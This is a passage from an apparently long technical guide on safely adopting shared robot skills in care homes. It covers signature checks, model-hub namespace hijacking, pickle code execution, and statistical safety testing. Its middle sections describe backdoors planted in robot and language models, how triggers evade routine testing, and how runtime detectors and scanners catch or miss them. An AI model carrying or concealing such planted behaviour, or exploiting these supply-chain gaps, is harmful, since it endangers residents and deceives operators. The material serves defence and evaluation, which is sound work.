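| Base | Fixed to a table | On wheels, parks within 5 cm of its target | Mismatch |
| Camera height | 0.7 m | 1.4 m | Mismatch |
| Control rate | 20 commands a second | 50 commands a second | Company can set it to 20 |
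| Gripper | 0 means open | 0 means closed | Company can convert it |
| Scaling table | Included, in metres | Controller accepts metres | Match |
| Cup in training | Empty, 60 g | Full, up to 550 g | Mismatch |
| Controller stiffness | Not stated | Known | Unknown |

The company should refuse to run this policy near residents in its present form, even though it would pass a check for parts alone, since both robots have an arm, a gripper and a camera. Its engineers can fix the control rate and the gripper convention in an afternoon. The camera, the moving base and the heavier cup probably call for further training on data from the care robot. That training would produce a new policy, and the developer's success rate would no longer apply to it. The company should treat the missing stiffness value as a mismatch until the developer supplies it.

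If the company goes ahead with an adapted version, its engineers should first run it with cold water and nobody within reach. Several signs of a bad match are easy to see. An arm that keeps stopping short may be receiving commands too fast or have a softer controller than the one used in training, and an arm that keeps overshooting may have a stiffer one. If the gripper closes on the cup but the arm can't lift it, the cup is probably too heavy for the arm. A hand that drifts when it should be still suggests the wrong scaling table. A policy that fails after someone nudges the camera depends too heavily on one viewpoint.

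These tests need to cover more than one robot. The company can replay the same recorded movement on every unit and measure where the hand ends up. A robot whose error is several times larger than the others', like the second arm in Lee and colleagues' experiment, needs its own calibration before it gets the skill.

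## Checking who made a skill and whether it hides planted behaviour

A skill that fits the care company's robots could still come from an impostor or have been altered along the way. RoboEarth recorded little that would help with either problem. Waibel and colleagues printed the database entry for a model that recognises a bottle. Two of its fields describe the model's origin, giving the algorithm that created it and the time of creation (14:39 on 8 November 2010). The entry for a map has the same two fields. Neither entry identifies the uploader or the data behind the file. Each entry links to a separate file at a web address, so someone could have replaced that file without changing the entry.

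The gap still existed in 2020. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) lists a vulnerability from that year in UR+, the add-on platform of the robot-arm maker Universal Robots, where the robot installed add-ons without any integrity check. According to another entry from 2020, add-ons ran with unlimited privileges.

A receiver can now do much better. The checks below go from the file itself to the people behind it, except for the file format check, which has to happen before anyone loads the file.

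### Comparing the hash

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one weight gives a completely different number. The receiver computes the hash of the download and compares it with the one the developer published.

A matching hash proves that the two files are identical, but not who made them. If the hash is on the same web page as the download, anyone who can replace one can probably replace both. The care company should get the hash separately, for example in the purchase contract.

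The comparison also has to cover the files that accompany the weights. Swapping one scaling table for another can make an arm move more than seven times as far on the same command, and the weights would still match their hash. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) demonstrates a similar attack on AI applications whose operators sign only some of the files. According to the paper, operators can prevent the attack by signing the whole release, including the surrounding code and metadata, and verifying it when the model runs. Few open model hubs do this, because developers treat templates and configuration files as freely editable.

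### Verifying the signature

A developer who signs skills keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Signing software uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, but only someone with the private key can produce it.

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a standard way to sign AI models in June 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signing tool lists every file in the release with its hash and puts one signature on the whole list. The signature is a separate file, so the model doesn't change. The format works for models of any type and size, so a robot developer could use it today for a policy, its scaling table and its configuration.

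A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly these files, but not that this person was entitled to have the key. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, cites the SolarWinds incident as an example of attackers signing malicious software. Its *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) recommends verifying a model straight after download and, ideally, again just before loading it.

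### Confirming who signed

Anyone can create a key and sign a malicious skill correctly, so the receiver needs a list of signers it accepts. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces*, designed such a check for robot skill stores. Their installation rule is

$$\text{accept} = \text{Verify}(pk,\ \text{SHA256}(m),\ \sigma)\ \wedge\ pk \in T$$

Here $m$ is the package, $\sigma$ the signature, $pk$ the signer's public key and $T$ the set of keys that the operator trusts. The first half checks the signature, and the second half checks whether the signer's key is in $T$. Each site keeps its own $T$, so a hospital can reject a publisher that a warehouse accepts, and the check works without an internet connection.

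Qin and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated attacks of each of five types on a laptop. In its strict setting, the software refused every package that came from an unknown publisher, had been altered, had a forged signature or came from a signer the operator had removed. It also refused 966 of the 1,000 attempts to install an old version with a known vulnerability. The other 34 succeeded because the software misread version names with stray spaces or pre-release suffixes. These good results depend on the strict setting, because by default the software warns about unsigned packages and packages from unknown signers but installs them anyway.

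A key can also be tied to a login. *Sentry* (2025) describes how this works in Sigstore, an open-source signing system. The signer logs in with an existing account, and a public log records the identity and the signature. The receiver then checks that the signer used a particular account. IBM's *Signature verification* instructions for its Granite language models tell users to confirm that the signer was Granite.Preview@ibm.com.

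Account names are a poor substitute for this check. Developers fetch a model from Hugging Face by its author's name and the model's name. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) found that when an author deleted an account, anyone could register the name again and upload a different model under the old address. They registered abandoned names that Google's and Microsoft's AI platforms still listed, and uploaded replacement models. When they deployed the listed models, the platforms fetched the replacements, which contained hidden code that gave the researchers access to the machines running them.

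This was a demonstration by security researchers, who told the companies about it. Google has since begun scanning daily for models whose author no longer exists. The most worrying case for a fleet operator is a model that has moved to a new owner. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so nothing seems wrong. But if the old account disappears and a stranger registers its name, the same request starts to fetch the stranger's model. An operator that compares the hash each time would notice the change, but one that checks for a signature by "the account with this name" might not, unless the hub prevents new owners from signing under recycled names.

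### Reading the record of origin and changes

Provenance is the record of who made a skill or model, what they made it from, and how it was changed. CoSAI distinguishes claims that a file is unaltered, claims about how a developer produced it, and claims about its properties, such as a test score. A developer can sign all three kinds. For the cup policy, a useful record would name the base model and its hash, the recordings used for training, the robot that supplied them, and every later round of fine-tuning. Each developer who modifies the model should add a new signature, so that a receiver can trace the chain of signatures back.

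A signed record proves who made the claims and that nobody has edited them since, but the claims can still be false or incomplete. Under CoSAI's remedy, receivers trust the claimant less after they discover a false statement. This protects later customers but doesn't help a resident who has already been scalded.

An honest record can also stop being useful when someone compresses the model to fit a smaller computer. The original developer signs the full weights, but people often run a compressed copy that somebody else made. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded repositories of compressed language models on Hugging Face. None included enough information for an outsider to reproduce the compressed files bit for bit. Missing records seem to be most of the problem. For four repositories, Liu and Tsai supplied two settings that the publishers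 had left out and reproduced seven of eight files exactly.

Their sample contained no robot policies, but a robot's onboard computer may need a compressed copy too. The simplest solution is for the receiver to download the signed original and compress it.

### Refusing files that can run code

Some model files can do harm before the robot moves. Python's pickle format can contain instructions that run as soon as a program loads the file. The alternative, safetensors, stores the weights with no way to run code during loading, as the security blog Hive Security explains. The receiver should check the format before opening a file and refuse pickle files from strangers. This check rules out one way of attacking the computer, but it doesn't show what the policy will do with the arm.

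A strict rule would exclude much of what is available. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), a study of about two million models on Hugging Face, found that only 6.6% of those released with weights used safetensors. The care company can ask the developer to convert the file. If its own engineers convert it, they should use an isolated computer, because they have to load the pickle file first.

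The connection that delivers commands to the robot also needs checking. NVD's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a flaw in LeRobot, Hugging Face's open-source robotics software. LeRobot can run a policy on a server and exchange observations and actions with the robot over a network. Versions up to 0.5.1 used pickle to unpack those messages and didn't check who had sent them, so an attacker who could reach the server or the robot's software over the network could run any code there. The Hacker News (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Positive Technologies' *Lerobot · Lerobot · CVE-2026-25874* lists versions before 0.6.0 as affected, so operators should update to 0.6.0 or later. Using a signed skill in a safe format would not have prevented an attack, because the flaw was in how LeRobot handled network messages.

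Attackers can also get in through supporting packages. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in robots that run on large AI models, cites a demonstration in which a compromised package of robot security software could steal credentials and allow an attacker to send false control messages.

### Who signs models today

Model signing has some large adopters. NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment, in which Google's data-science site Kaggle took part, that automatically signed models during upload using the uploader's account. IBM signs Granite models but calls the feature experimental, and Red Hat's *Model Transparency* is a technology preview. Sigstore's signing tool still had "alpha" status in October 2025, according to the package page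 for *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025).

A signature offers protection only if someone verifies it, and verification has not kept up with signing. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) notes that verification during download is still a manual step on the servers that run models.

None of these adopters runs a robot skill store. NVIDIA develops models for robots, but its announcement names none of them, and its worked example is a model for dashboard cameras. Launch coverage of the Unitree, Hugging Face and LimX stores doesn't mention signatures, so a buyer should also ask each store whether it signs skills and how to verify a download independently.

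### Testing whether one model descends from another

When the record is missing or the receiver doubts it, an engineer can check whether one model descends from another by comparing their weights directly, if both sets are available. The engineer can also use statistical tests to infer descent from outputs alone, since a fine-tuned model usually still responds much like its parent.

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, send the same $T$ short, random prompts to a suspected parent $f$ and the model under test $g$. They count how often both produce the same next token, meaning a word or part of a word:

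$$\mu = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} \mathbb{1}\big(f(x_j) = g(x_j)\big)$$

Unrelated models sometimes agree too, so the test also measures how often $g$ agrees with each of a set of control models. It reports that $g$ descends from $f$ only if $g$ agrees with $f$ significantly more often than with every control.

Suppose $g$ agrees with the suspected parent on 40% of prompts and with the closest control on 30%. With 100 prompts, the standard error of the difference is about 6.7 percentage points, so the ten-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 3,000 prompts, the standard error falls to about 1.2 points, and the same gap is more than eight standard errors wide.

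On two collections with more than 600 language models in total, 5% to 10% of the family relationships the test reported were wrong (a precision of 90% to 95%), and it missed 10% to 20% of the real ones (a recall of 80% to 90%). With more prompts, the test found more true descendants but also flagged more unrelated models that happened to be similar. The choice of controls matters a lot. With only four, precision fell to 55% on the collection of larger models. The researchers did not try to handle developers who deliberately disguise a model's origin, which is when a receiver would most want the test.

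*Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a later method that lists a model's possible relatives and controls how often the list is incomplete. In one experiment with two true relatives among 50 candidates, the list included both 96% of the time and contained 2.1 models on average.

Both methods are for language models, and their error rates do not apply to robot policies. The care company could use a test of this kind to learn that the cup policy probably comes from a base model with a known problem, but the test could not show that the policy has no problems of its own.

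### Why a valid signature doesn't settle safety

The cup policy could pass every check so far and still be dangerous. Qin and colleagues explicitly exclude the case where a trusted signer uploads malicious code. The signer may not know about the problem, because it may have come with the base model or with someone else's training data.

Planted behaviour, which security researchers call a backdoor, is behaviour deliberately trained into a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports that a successfully backdoored model misbehaves on close to 100% of inputs containing the trigger. On ordinary inputs, the paper's small language models remain about 88% accurate, the same as before the backdoor was planted. Research has found that vision-language-action models can also perform normally in ordinary tests and misbehave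 when a trigger is present.

More ordinary testing is a weak defence. Suppose something that acts as a trigger turns up by chance in one handover in 10,000. The probability of not seeing it in 1,000 test handovers is

$$(1 - 0.0001)^{1000} \approx 0.90$$

The policy would pass nine times out of ten. At 20,000 handovers a day, the care company's fleet would then encounter the trigger about twice a day. An attacker could also choose a trigger that never turns up by chance and bring it along when they want to use it.

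### Detecting planted behaviour while the robot runs

Since a receiver can't test for a trigger it doesn't know, some detectors look for unusual activity inside the network. These detectors need access to the policy's internal values, so a receiver can't use them on a policy that runs behind a closed interface.

*TMT* (2026) introduces one for vision-language-action models. The policy turns camera images and instructions into lists of numbers, which pass through the layers of the network. One part of the detector learns what these numbers look like in ordinary runs as they enter the first layer. Another part learns how they normally change from one layer to the next. If $s_M$ and $s_D$ are the two scores for unusualness, and $\tau_M$ and $\tau_D$ are thresholds set on ordinary runs, the alarm goes off when

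$$s_M > \tau_M \quad \text{or} \quad s_D > \tau_D$$

The researchers fitted the detector on three simulated tasks and tested it on others, with three kinds of planted behaviour.

| Effect of the planted behaviour | Runs with the trigger that raised an alarm | Ordinary runs that raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The robot fails its task | 100% | 0.57% |
| The robot pursues a different goal | 83.43% | 8.57% |
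| The gripper opens when it shouldn't | 73.6% | 0% |

The last row matters most for a robot holding hot tea, and it has the lowest detection rate. If the 8.57% false alarm rate carried over to the care company, its robots would raise about 1,700 false alarms a day, and staff would probably start ignoring them. Even a rate of 0.57% would mean about 114 a day.

In tests on a real robot arm, the detector caught every run with the trigger and raised no false alarms. This is encouraging, though the tests covered only four tasks. The detector selects which layers to monitor after it has flagged and confirmed an incident on a familiar task, so it may be weaker before then.

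*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes software meant to keep the robot working as well as raise an alarm. When the internal values look abnormal, the software searches for a small part of the camera image that is responsible. It covers candidate regions one at a time and checks whether the values return to normal. If they do, it fills in the covered region to match the surroundings and lets the policy continue. If the values stay abnormal whichever region is covered, the system goes into a fail-safe state.

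In simulation, one kind of planted behaviour succeeded every time without a defence. The TrustVLA defence cut its success rate to 7.0% on average, with a range of 0.6% to 9.5% across four sets of tasks. Performance on ordinary runs stayed within about a percentage point of the original. Compressing the images or adding noise to them takes much less computation, but the planted behaviour still succeeded every time.

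TrustVLA is for triggers that occupy a small part of the image. For changes to the whole image, or triggers that can't be separated from the objects in the task, it is meant only to detect the problem and stop the robot. Near a resident, stopping seems the better response in every case, because a robot that paints over part of its camera image and carries on might cover up a person's hand.

### Scanning a model before use

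It would be better to find planted behaviour before installation. Most published figures for this come from language models and models that match images with text.

| Method | What it examines | Planted behaviour found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | Whole language models | 36 of 41 models | 0 of 13 clean models |
| AMDET, on the image-text model CLIP | Whole models | About 91% of affected models | About 13% of alarms were wrong |
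| Detector for altered internal signals, image search | Single inputs | 1,386 of 1,500 | 9.93% of clean inputs |
| The same detector, refusal of requests | Single inputs | 500 of 500 | 2.6% of clean inputs |

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the figures for Microsoft's scanner. The scanner tries to make a model reproduce examples it memorised when the behaviour was planted, then looks for recurring strings that could be the trigger. The result in the table is for models whose planted behaviour is always the same output. On six models planted with a more variable behaviour, writing insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all cases. It may also miss triggers that depend on context. It raised no false alarms on thirteen clean models, but with so few models, the true false-alarm rate could still be up to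 about 20%.

AMDET, from *Assimilation Matters* (2025), takes about five or six minutes per model, so a store could run something similar on every upload. The detector in the last two rows comes from *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026). According to the paper's limitations section, the researchers calibrated the detector against the same kind of planted behaviour they tested it on. An attacker who used another kind might evade it more often.

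A store that scanned its whole catalogue could also get mostly false alarms, because planted behaviour is rare. For example, if 10 of a store's 10,000 skills contained planted behaviour, a scanner that finds 90% of such skills and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones would flag nine of the ten and about 500 harmless skills. Someone would have to investigate all the flagged skills to find the nine, and the tenth would still be on sale.

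A scanner that gives investigators a lead would make this work easier. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced a group of phrases close to a language model's actual trigger. None of these phrases set off the planted behaviour, but an investigator could use them to decide what to test next. For a robot policy, the lead might be a type of object or a part of the scene.

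### Removing planted behaviour

The care company already expects to train the cup policy further on data from its own robots, but it should not count on this to remove planted behaviour. Fu and colleagues tested their defence against one form of planted behaviour that persists after further training on clean data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reaches a similar conclusion about ordinary safety training for language models, but also reports that a more specialised kind of training removed planted behaviour more effectively, even when the defenders didn't know the trigger.

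For robot policies, *TMT* describes a method that uses the affected policy as its own teacher. Let $\pi$ be the original policy, $\pi_\psi$ the copy being repaired, $o$ an ordinary observation and $\tilde{o}$ the matching observation with the trigger. The instruction is the same for both and is left out here. Training minimises the average of

$$\|\pi_\psi(o) - \pi(o)\|^2 + \|\pi_\psi(\tilde{o}) - \pi(o)\|^2$$

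The first term keeps the copy's ordinary behaviour the same. The second trains the copy to behave with the trigger present as the original does without it. After this training, the policies completed 92.2% to 95.5% of their tasks with the trigger present, and their success rates without it changed by at most 2.2%.

However, somebody has to know the trigger to produce $\tilde{o}$. The method can therefore repair a policy after a detector or an accident has revealed the problem, but it can't clean a download as a precaution. The repair also changes the weights, so the original signature no longer applies and the company has to test the policy again.

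The care company could avoid a stranger's weights by taking a signed base model from a developer it has reason to trust and training it on its own recordings of handovers. This would cost more than downloading a shared skill, and the company would still depend on the base model's developer, but it would know where the handover data came from.

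## Testing the skill in simulation and in supervised trials

The care company now has to test its cup policy. Whether its engineers retrained the developer's weights or started from a signed base model, nobody has seen the new policy run on the company's robots. The engineers need to measure how often it hands over the cup and how often it does something dangerous. A few dozen runs give a rough success rate, but measuring rare dangerous events takes thousands.

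### Writing the acceptance criteria first

Acceptance criteria are the results a policy must achieve before it moves to the next stage. The engineers should write them down before the first run, because someone who has just watched a promising policy spill a drink will be tempted to discount the run on the grounds that the cup was too full. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording each run's starting state, any retries and any human help, and setting the stopping rule in advance when trials are limited.

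For the cup policy, the criteria might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Criterion | What the engineers count | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Safety gate | The gripper opens before the person holds the cup, the arm hits the person, or the drink lands on them | None in 3,000 runs |
| Task success | The person has the cup within 30 seconds, without help from staff | At least 90% of runs |
| Intervention | The supervisor stops the robot or catches the cup | Always a task failure, and also a safety failure if it prevented one of the events above |

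If $D$ is the number of dangerous events and $S$ the number of successes in $n$ runs, the rule is

$$\text{pass} \iff D = 0 \ \text{ and } \ S/n \ge 0.9$$

Combining task success and safety into one score would be a mistake, because a high success rate can outweigh dangerous failures. Suppose task success counts for 80% of the score and safety for 20%. A policy that succeeds in 99% of runs and avoids danger in 97% would score 98.6, while one that succeeds in 90% and is never dangerous would score 92. The higher-scoring policy would cause about 600 dangerous events a day across the company's 20,000 daily handovers. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem in Silicon Language by using a separate safety gate.

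Success rates also miss other differences between policies. In *RoboEval* (2025), which compared five types of policy on eight two-armed tasks, the policy with the most successes led on only 34 of 104 comparisons using other measures. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a real-robot test of policies trained with one of two automatic reward signals to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The researchers chose their main measure, how often a policy went for the wrong object, before the first trial, and ran 120 trials per condition, in random order within each round. The two groups had similar success rates, 17.5% and 20.0%. But in 26 rounds only the first group's policy went for the wrong object, compared with 9 rounds in which only the second group's did.

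### Simulators and how to check them

Testing starts in simulation, where a spill can't hurt anyone. A physics simulator calculates movement from equations for mass, friction and contact, and engineers have to give it a model of the robot, the room and every object. A learned video simulator, also called a world model, is a neural network trained on recordings of robots. It takes the current camera images and the policy's next movements, and generates the images the cameras would probably show afterwards. The policy responds to those images with new movements, and the loop repeats.

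Researchers check a simulator by running several policies both in the simulator and on real robots, then comparing the success rates, mostly with three measures.

- The Pearson correlation $r$ is 1 when the simulated and real rates lie on a rising straight line.
- The Spearman correlation $\rho$ uses only the order of the policies, and is 1 when the order is the same.
- The mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) measures how costly the ordering mistakes are. For each policy, it takes the largest real difference between that policy and any other that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, then averages these differences over all policies:

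$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\ |R_i - R_j|\cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{simulator reverses } i \text{ and } j]$$

Here $R_i$ is the real success rate of policy $i$. Suppose three policies succeed in 90%, 80% and 50% of real runs and in 60%, 65% and 20% of simulated ones. The Pearson correlation is high, at 0.94, but the simulation ranks the top two policies in the wrong order, so $\rho$ is only 0.5. Their real success rates differ by ten points, so MMRV is $(0.1 + 0.1 + 0)/3 \approx 0.07$. The simulated rates are also 15 to 30 points too low, which none of the three measures captures. This matters because the care company needs to know the failure rate as well as which version is best.

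SIMPLER, a 2024 project, established much of this approach. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) explains that SIMPLER took policies trained on real data and ran them in simulation to check whether the simulator preserved their relative performance. Later projects cover many more scenes, but several still use mean maximum rank violation (MMRV).

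### Testing Gemini Robotics policies in generated video

A December 2025 study is the most relevant for a receiver because it used simulation to look for danger as well as to rank policies. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind (2025) further trained the video model Veo 2 on robot recordings. The adapted model generates matching views for four cameras. The team tested eight versions of a policy for ALOHA 2, the two-armed table-top robot, on five tasks, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions had typing errors or were in another language. Each simulated run lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it succeeded.

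The team compared the simulator's results with more than 1,600 real runs. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the eight versions accurately, and its success rates correlated strongly with the real ones. The simulated rates were lower.

They then used an image editor to add a coloured cloth as a new background, a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. They rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects to check the predictions. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that toys would matter least, a new background more and a new object most ($r = 0.86$, MMRV 0.06). The videos also showed why the policy failed with new objects. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a more familiar banana.

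For the safety tests, a language model helped select scenes that combined a hazard with an ambiguous request, so that the problem was clear only from the picture and the words together. When told "Quick, grab the red block!", the simulated gripper touched a person's hand on its way to the block. When told "close the laptop", the robot closed the lid on a pair of scissors. The team recreated these scenes with real props and saw the same unsafe behaviour.

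This is a good way to find hazards, but a search that finds none is weak evidence of safety, because the team reports examples rather than the share of real hazards that the simulator finds. Contact with small objects remained difficult to simulate, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling something else. Eight seconds may also be too short for a handover to someone who reaches slowly. A physics simulator wouldn't necessarily do better with tea, since the team notes that liquids are hard to simulate that way.

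### What newer simulators get right and what they miss

Newer simulators often rank policies very well. Many of the comparisons use RoboArena, a network of seven universities that test policies on real robots (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, *RoboArena*, 2025). The learned simulator in *RoboWorld* (2026) reproduced RoboArena's ranking of eight policies with $r = 0.989$, using 100 hours on H100 graphics processors. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports $r = 0.96$ against 752 of the network's tests of picking up objects. Its correlations for opening and closing things were also positive but much less certain, because there were fewer real runs to compare with.

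How well simulated results match real ones depends a lot on the simulator, the task and the policies. *SimFoundry* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.911 for its own scenes, but the correlation for the same policies in another simulator, PolaRiS, was more than 0.59 lower. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation was 0.96 for general handling tasks and 0.84 overall, and precision tasks suffered most from the gap between simulation and reality. *RoboLab* (2026) reports a perfect ranking, but of only four policies, which have just 24 possible orders. A survey, *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank one that gets into new situations. A freshly adapted cup policy might well get into such situations.

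Learned simulators can overestimate or underestimate a policy's success rate. In *GroundedDream* (2026), two learned simulators overestimated success, mostly for weaker policies. A learned simulator that *PrimeSim* (2026) used for comparison underestimated the success rates of the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 percentage points, while PrimeSim's own simulator stayed within 7 points for all eight policies. Both papers measured these errors against a conventional simulator, not real robots. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) compared generated runs with real ones and found overestimates on some subtasks and underestimates on others. *ProWorld* (2026) describes an especially worrying error for a robot carrying tea, in which the gripper misses an object but the generated video shows it lifting the object anyway.

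Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested whether learned simulators reproduce failures correctly in *WorldFailBench*. They compared seven learned simulators with a conventional one on 20 two-armed tasks, using five policies and 50 reference runs per policy and task. They also repeated the reference runs to measure how much results vary by chance.

| Measure | Rerun of the reference | Seven learned simulators |
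|---|---|---|
| Correlation of success rates, per task | 0.94 | −0.31 to 0.60 |
| Average error in how often each type of failure occurs | 6 points | 16 to 34 points |
| Correlation of where in the task policies fail | 0.90 | −0.12 to 0.10 |

The correlations in the first row are far below RoboWorld's 0.989. The simulators and policies differ, but part of the reason is probably that RoboWorld compared scores pooled over many tasks, while Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlation within each task and then averaged the results. Mistakes on single tasks can cancel out in a pooled score. The care company has only one task, so the per-task figures are closer to its situation.

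The learned simulators were also bad at predicting when a small change in the scene would make a policy fail. In one reference scene, moving a cup another 4 cm cut success from 100% to 0%. In another, turning a bottle by 20 degrees did the same. For the bottle, four of the seven learned simulators predicted that success would rise, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. Across 60 pairs of scenes, 95.2% of the simulators' predictions understated the change.

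Zhang and colleagues also compared six of the simulators with a real G1 humanoid on two tasks, sweeping up trash and collecting clothes. The simulator that best reproduced the robot's failures in sweeping was not the best for collecting clothes. A simulator's good result on another task is therefore weak evidence that it will be accurate for handovers.

The care company can use simulation to reject bad versions cheaply and to find scenes worth setting up in real trials. Simulated runs should not count towards the 3,000 runs in its safety gate.

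### How many clean runs are enough

Let $p$ be the probability of a dangerous event in one run. If the runs are independent, the probability that all $n$ are clean is $(1-p)^n$. To get an upper limit on $p$ at 95% confidence, set this probability to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 50 clean runs, this gives 5.8%. If the true rate were any higher, fewer than one test in twenty would come out clean. With one dangerous event in 50 runs, the calculation also includes the ways to get exactly one:

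$$(1-p)^{50} + 50\,p\,(1-p)^{49} = 0.05$$

The solution is about 9.1%. To find how many clean runs it takes to show a rate below some limit, solve the first equation for $n$:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

| Dangerous events | Runs | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Events a day at that rate, in 20,000 handovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5.8% | about 1,160 |
| 1 | 50 | 9.1% | about 1,830 |
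| 0 | 299 | 1% | 200 |
| 0 | 2,995 | 0.1% | 20 |
| 0 | 299,572 | 0.001% | 0.2 |

Robotics researchers typically run 10 to 60 real trials per policy. Even if every trial succeeds, the true failure rate could still be 26% after 10 trials or 4.9% after 60. That many trials is enough for deciding which research idea to pursue, but not for deciding that a robot is ready to work around residents.

The last row corresponds to a scald about every five days across the fleet. At two minutes a run, reaching it would take almost 10,000 robot-hours. The company can get there with fewer runs by splitting a scald into two steps:

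$$P(\text{scald}) = P(\text{early release}) \times P(\text{scald} \mid \text{early release})$$

Engineers can count early releases in trials that use cold water. Suppose 2,995 runs without an early release put the rate below 0.1%, and lids and cooler tea ensure that at most one early release in 100 scalds anyone. The chance that a run scalds someone through an early release is then at most 0.001%. The company would need separate evidence for the one-in-100 figure, and the calculation doesn't cover scalds with other causes.

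All these figures assume that the test runs are a fair sample of the handovers the robots will make. Repeating the same scene doesn't give the same information as trying new ones. Suppose the 50 clean runs consist of five table layouts with ten repeats each, and the policy always does the same thing in the same layout. The engineers have then really seen five cases, and the upper limit is $1 - 0.05^{1/5}$, or 45%. In practice the truth will be somewhere between 5.8% and 45%. (A planted trigger escapes the calculation altogether, since an attacker decides when it appears.)

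### Stopping a test early

Thousands of runs are expensive, so engineers will want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But if they check an ordinary statistical test after every run and stop at the first favourable result, they are more likely to reach a wrong conclusion, because each check is another chance for the skill to pass by luck.

Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, designed a test called STEP that allows for this when comparing two policies. The evaluator first chooses the maximum number of runs and the acceptable probability of wrongly declaring the new policy better. STEP then computes whether to stop or continue for every possible pair of success counts after each run. It spreads the allowed error evenly over all the runs, so checking results early doesn't push the total above the chosen limit.

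STEP needed up to 32% fewer runs than earlier tests that also allow early stopping. On a real robot folding a towel, two policies succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 runs each, and testing with STEP could have stopped after 19 to 23 runs per policy, depending on the maximum number of runs chosen. When two policies succeeded in 68% and 76% of 100 runs putting a carrot on a plate, STEP and the tests it was compared with were all inconclusive.

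Its successor, N-SCORE, also accepts partial credit. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, keep a running number $X$ that starts at 1 and changes after each pair of runs:

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\,\big[1 + \xi\,(r_{1,n} - r_{0,n})\big]$$

Here $r_{1,n}$ and $r_{0,n}$ are the new and old policies' scores between 0 and 1, and $\xi$ sets how strongly $X$ reacts. If the new policy is no better, $X$ is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. The evaluator can therefore check after every pair and stop when $X$ reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that the new policy is better. For example, if $\xi$ stayed at 0.5 and the new policy succeeded every time while the old one failed, $X$ would grow by half each time and pass 20 after eight pairs. In the researchers' tests, N-SCORE needed up to 70% fewer runs than a test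 of fixed size and up to 50% fewer than the best early-stopping test that counts only success and failure.

*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for ranking more than two policies. It gives more runs to the policies that are hardest to tell apart and needs up to 50% fewer real runs than comparably rigorous methods. Simulation results can help determine where it starts. If the simulator is wrong, the test may take longer, but the limit on wrong rankings still holds. This seems the right way to use a simulator that the company only partly trusts.

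All three methods help the company choose between adapted versions, but they don't test one policy against a safety limit. Partial credit is also unsuitable for the safety gate, because a policy that reaches, offers the cup, waits and then drops it has completed most of the task.

The gate's test can stop early, because a single dangerous event fails the policy. A policy that is dangerous in 2% of runs will fail after about 50 runs on average. The engineers should then find the cause, change the policy and start again from zero. They must not extend the test to rescue the failed policy. Suppose they plan 2,995 clean runs, see one failure and continue to 4,742, the number that would have allowed one failure if they had planned for it from the start. A policy with a true failure rate of 0.1% would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

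Repeated testing can still let a bad policy pass. A policy that fails in 5% of runs has a 7.7% chance of completing 50 runs without a failure. If the engineers test five versions with that same failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is 33%. The record should list every version tested, including those that failed.

### What RoboArena shows about different laboratories

In RoboArena, each laboratory chooses its own tasks and scenes. A central server assigns the evaluator two policies without revealing which they are. The evaluator runs them one after the other from closely matched starting positions, gives each a progress score from 0 to 100, says which was better and explains why.

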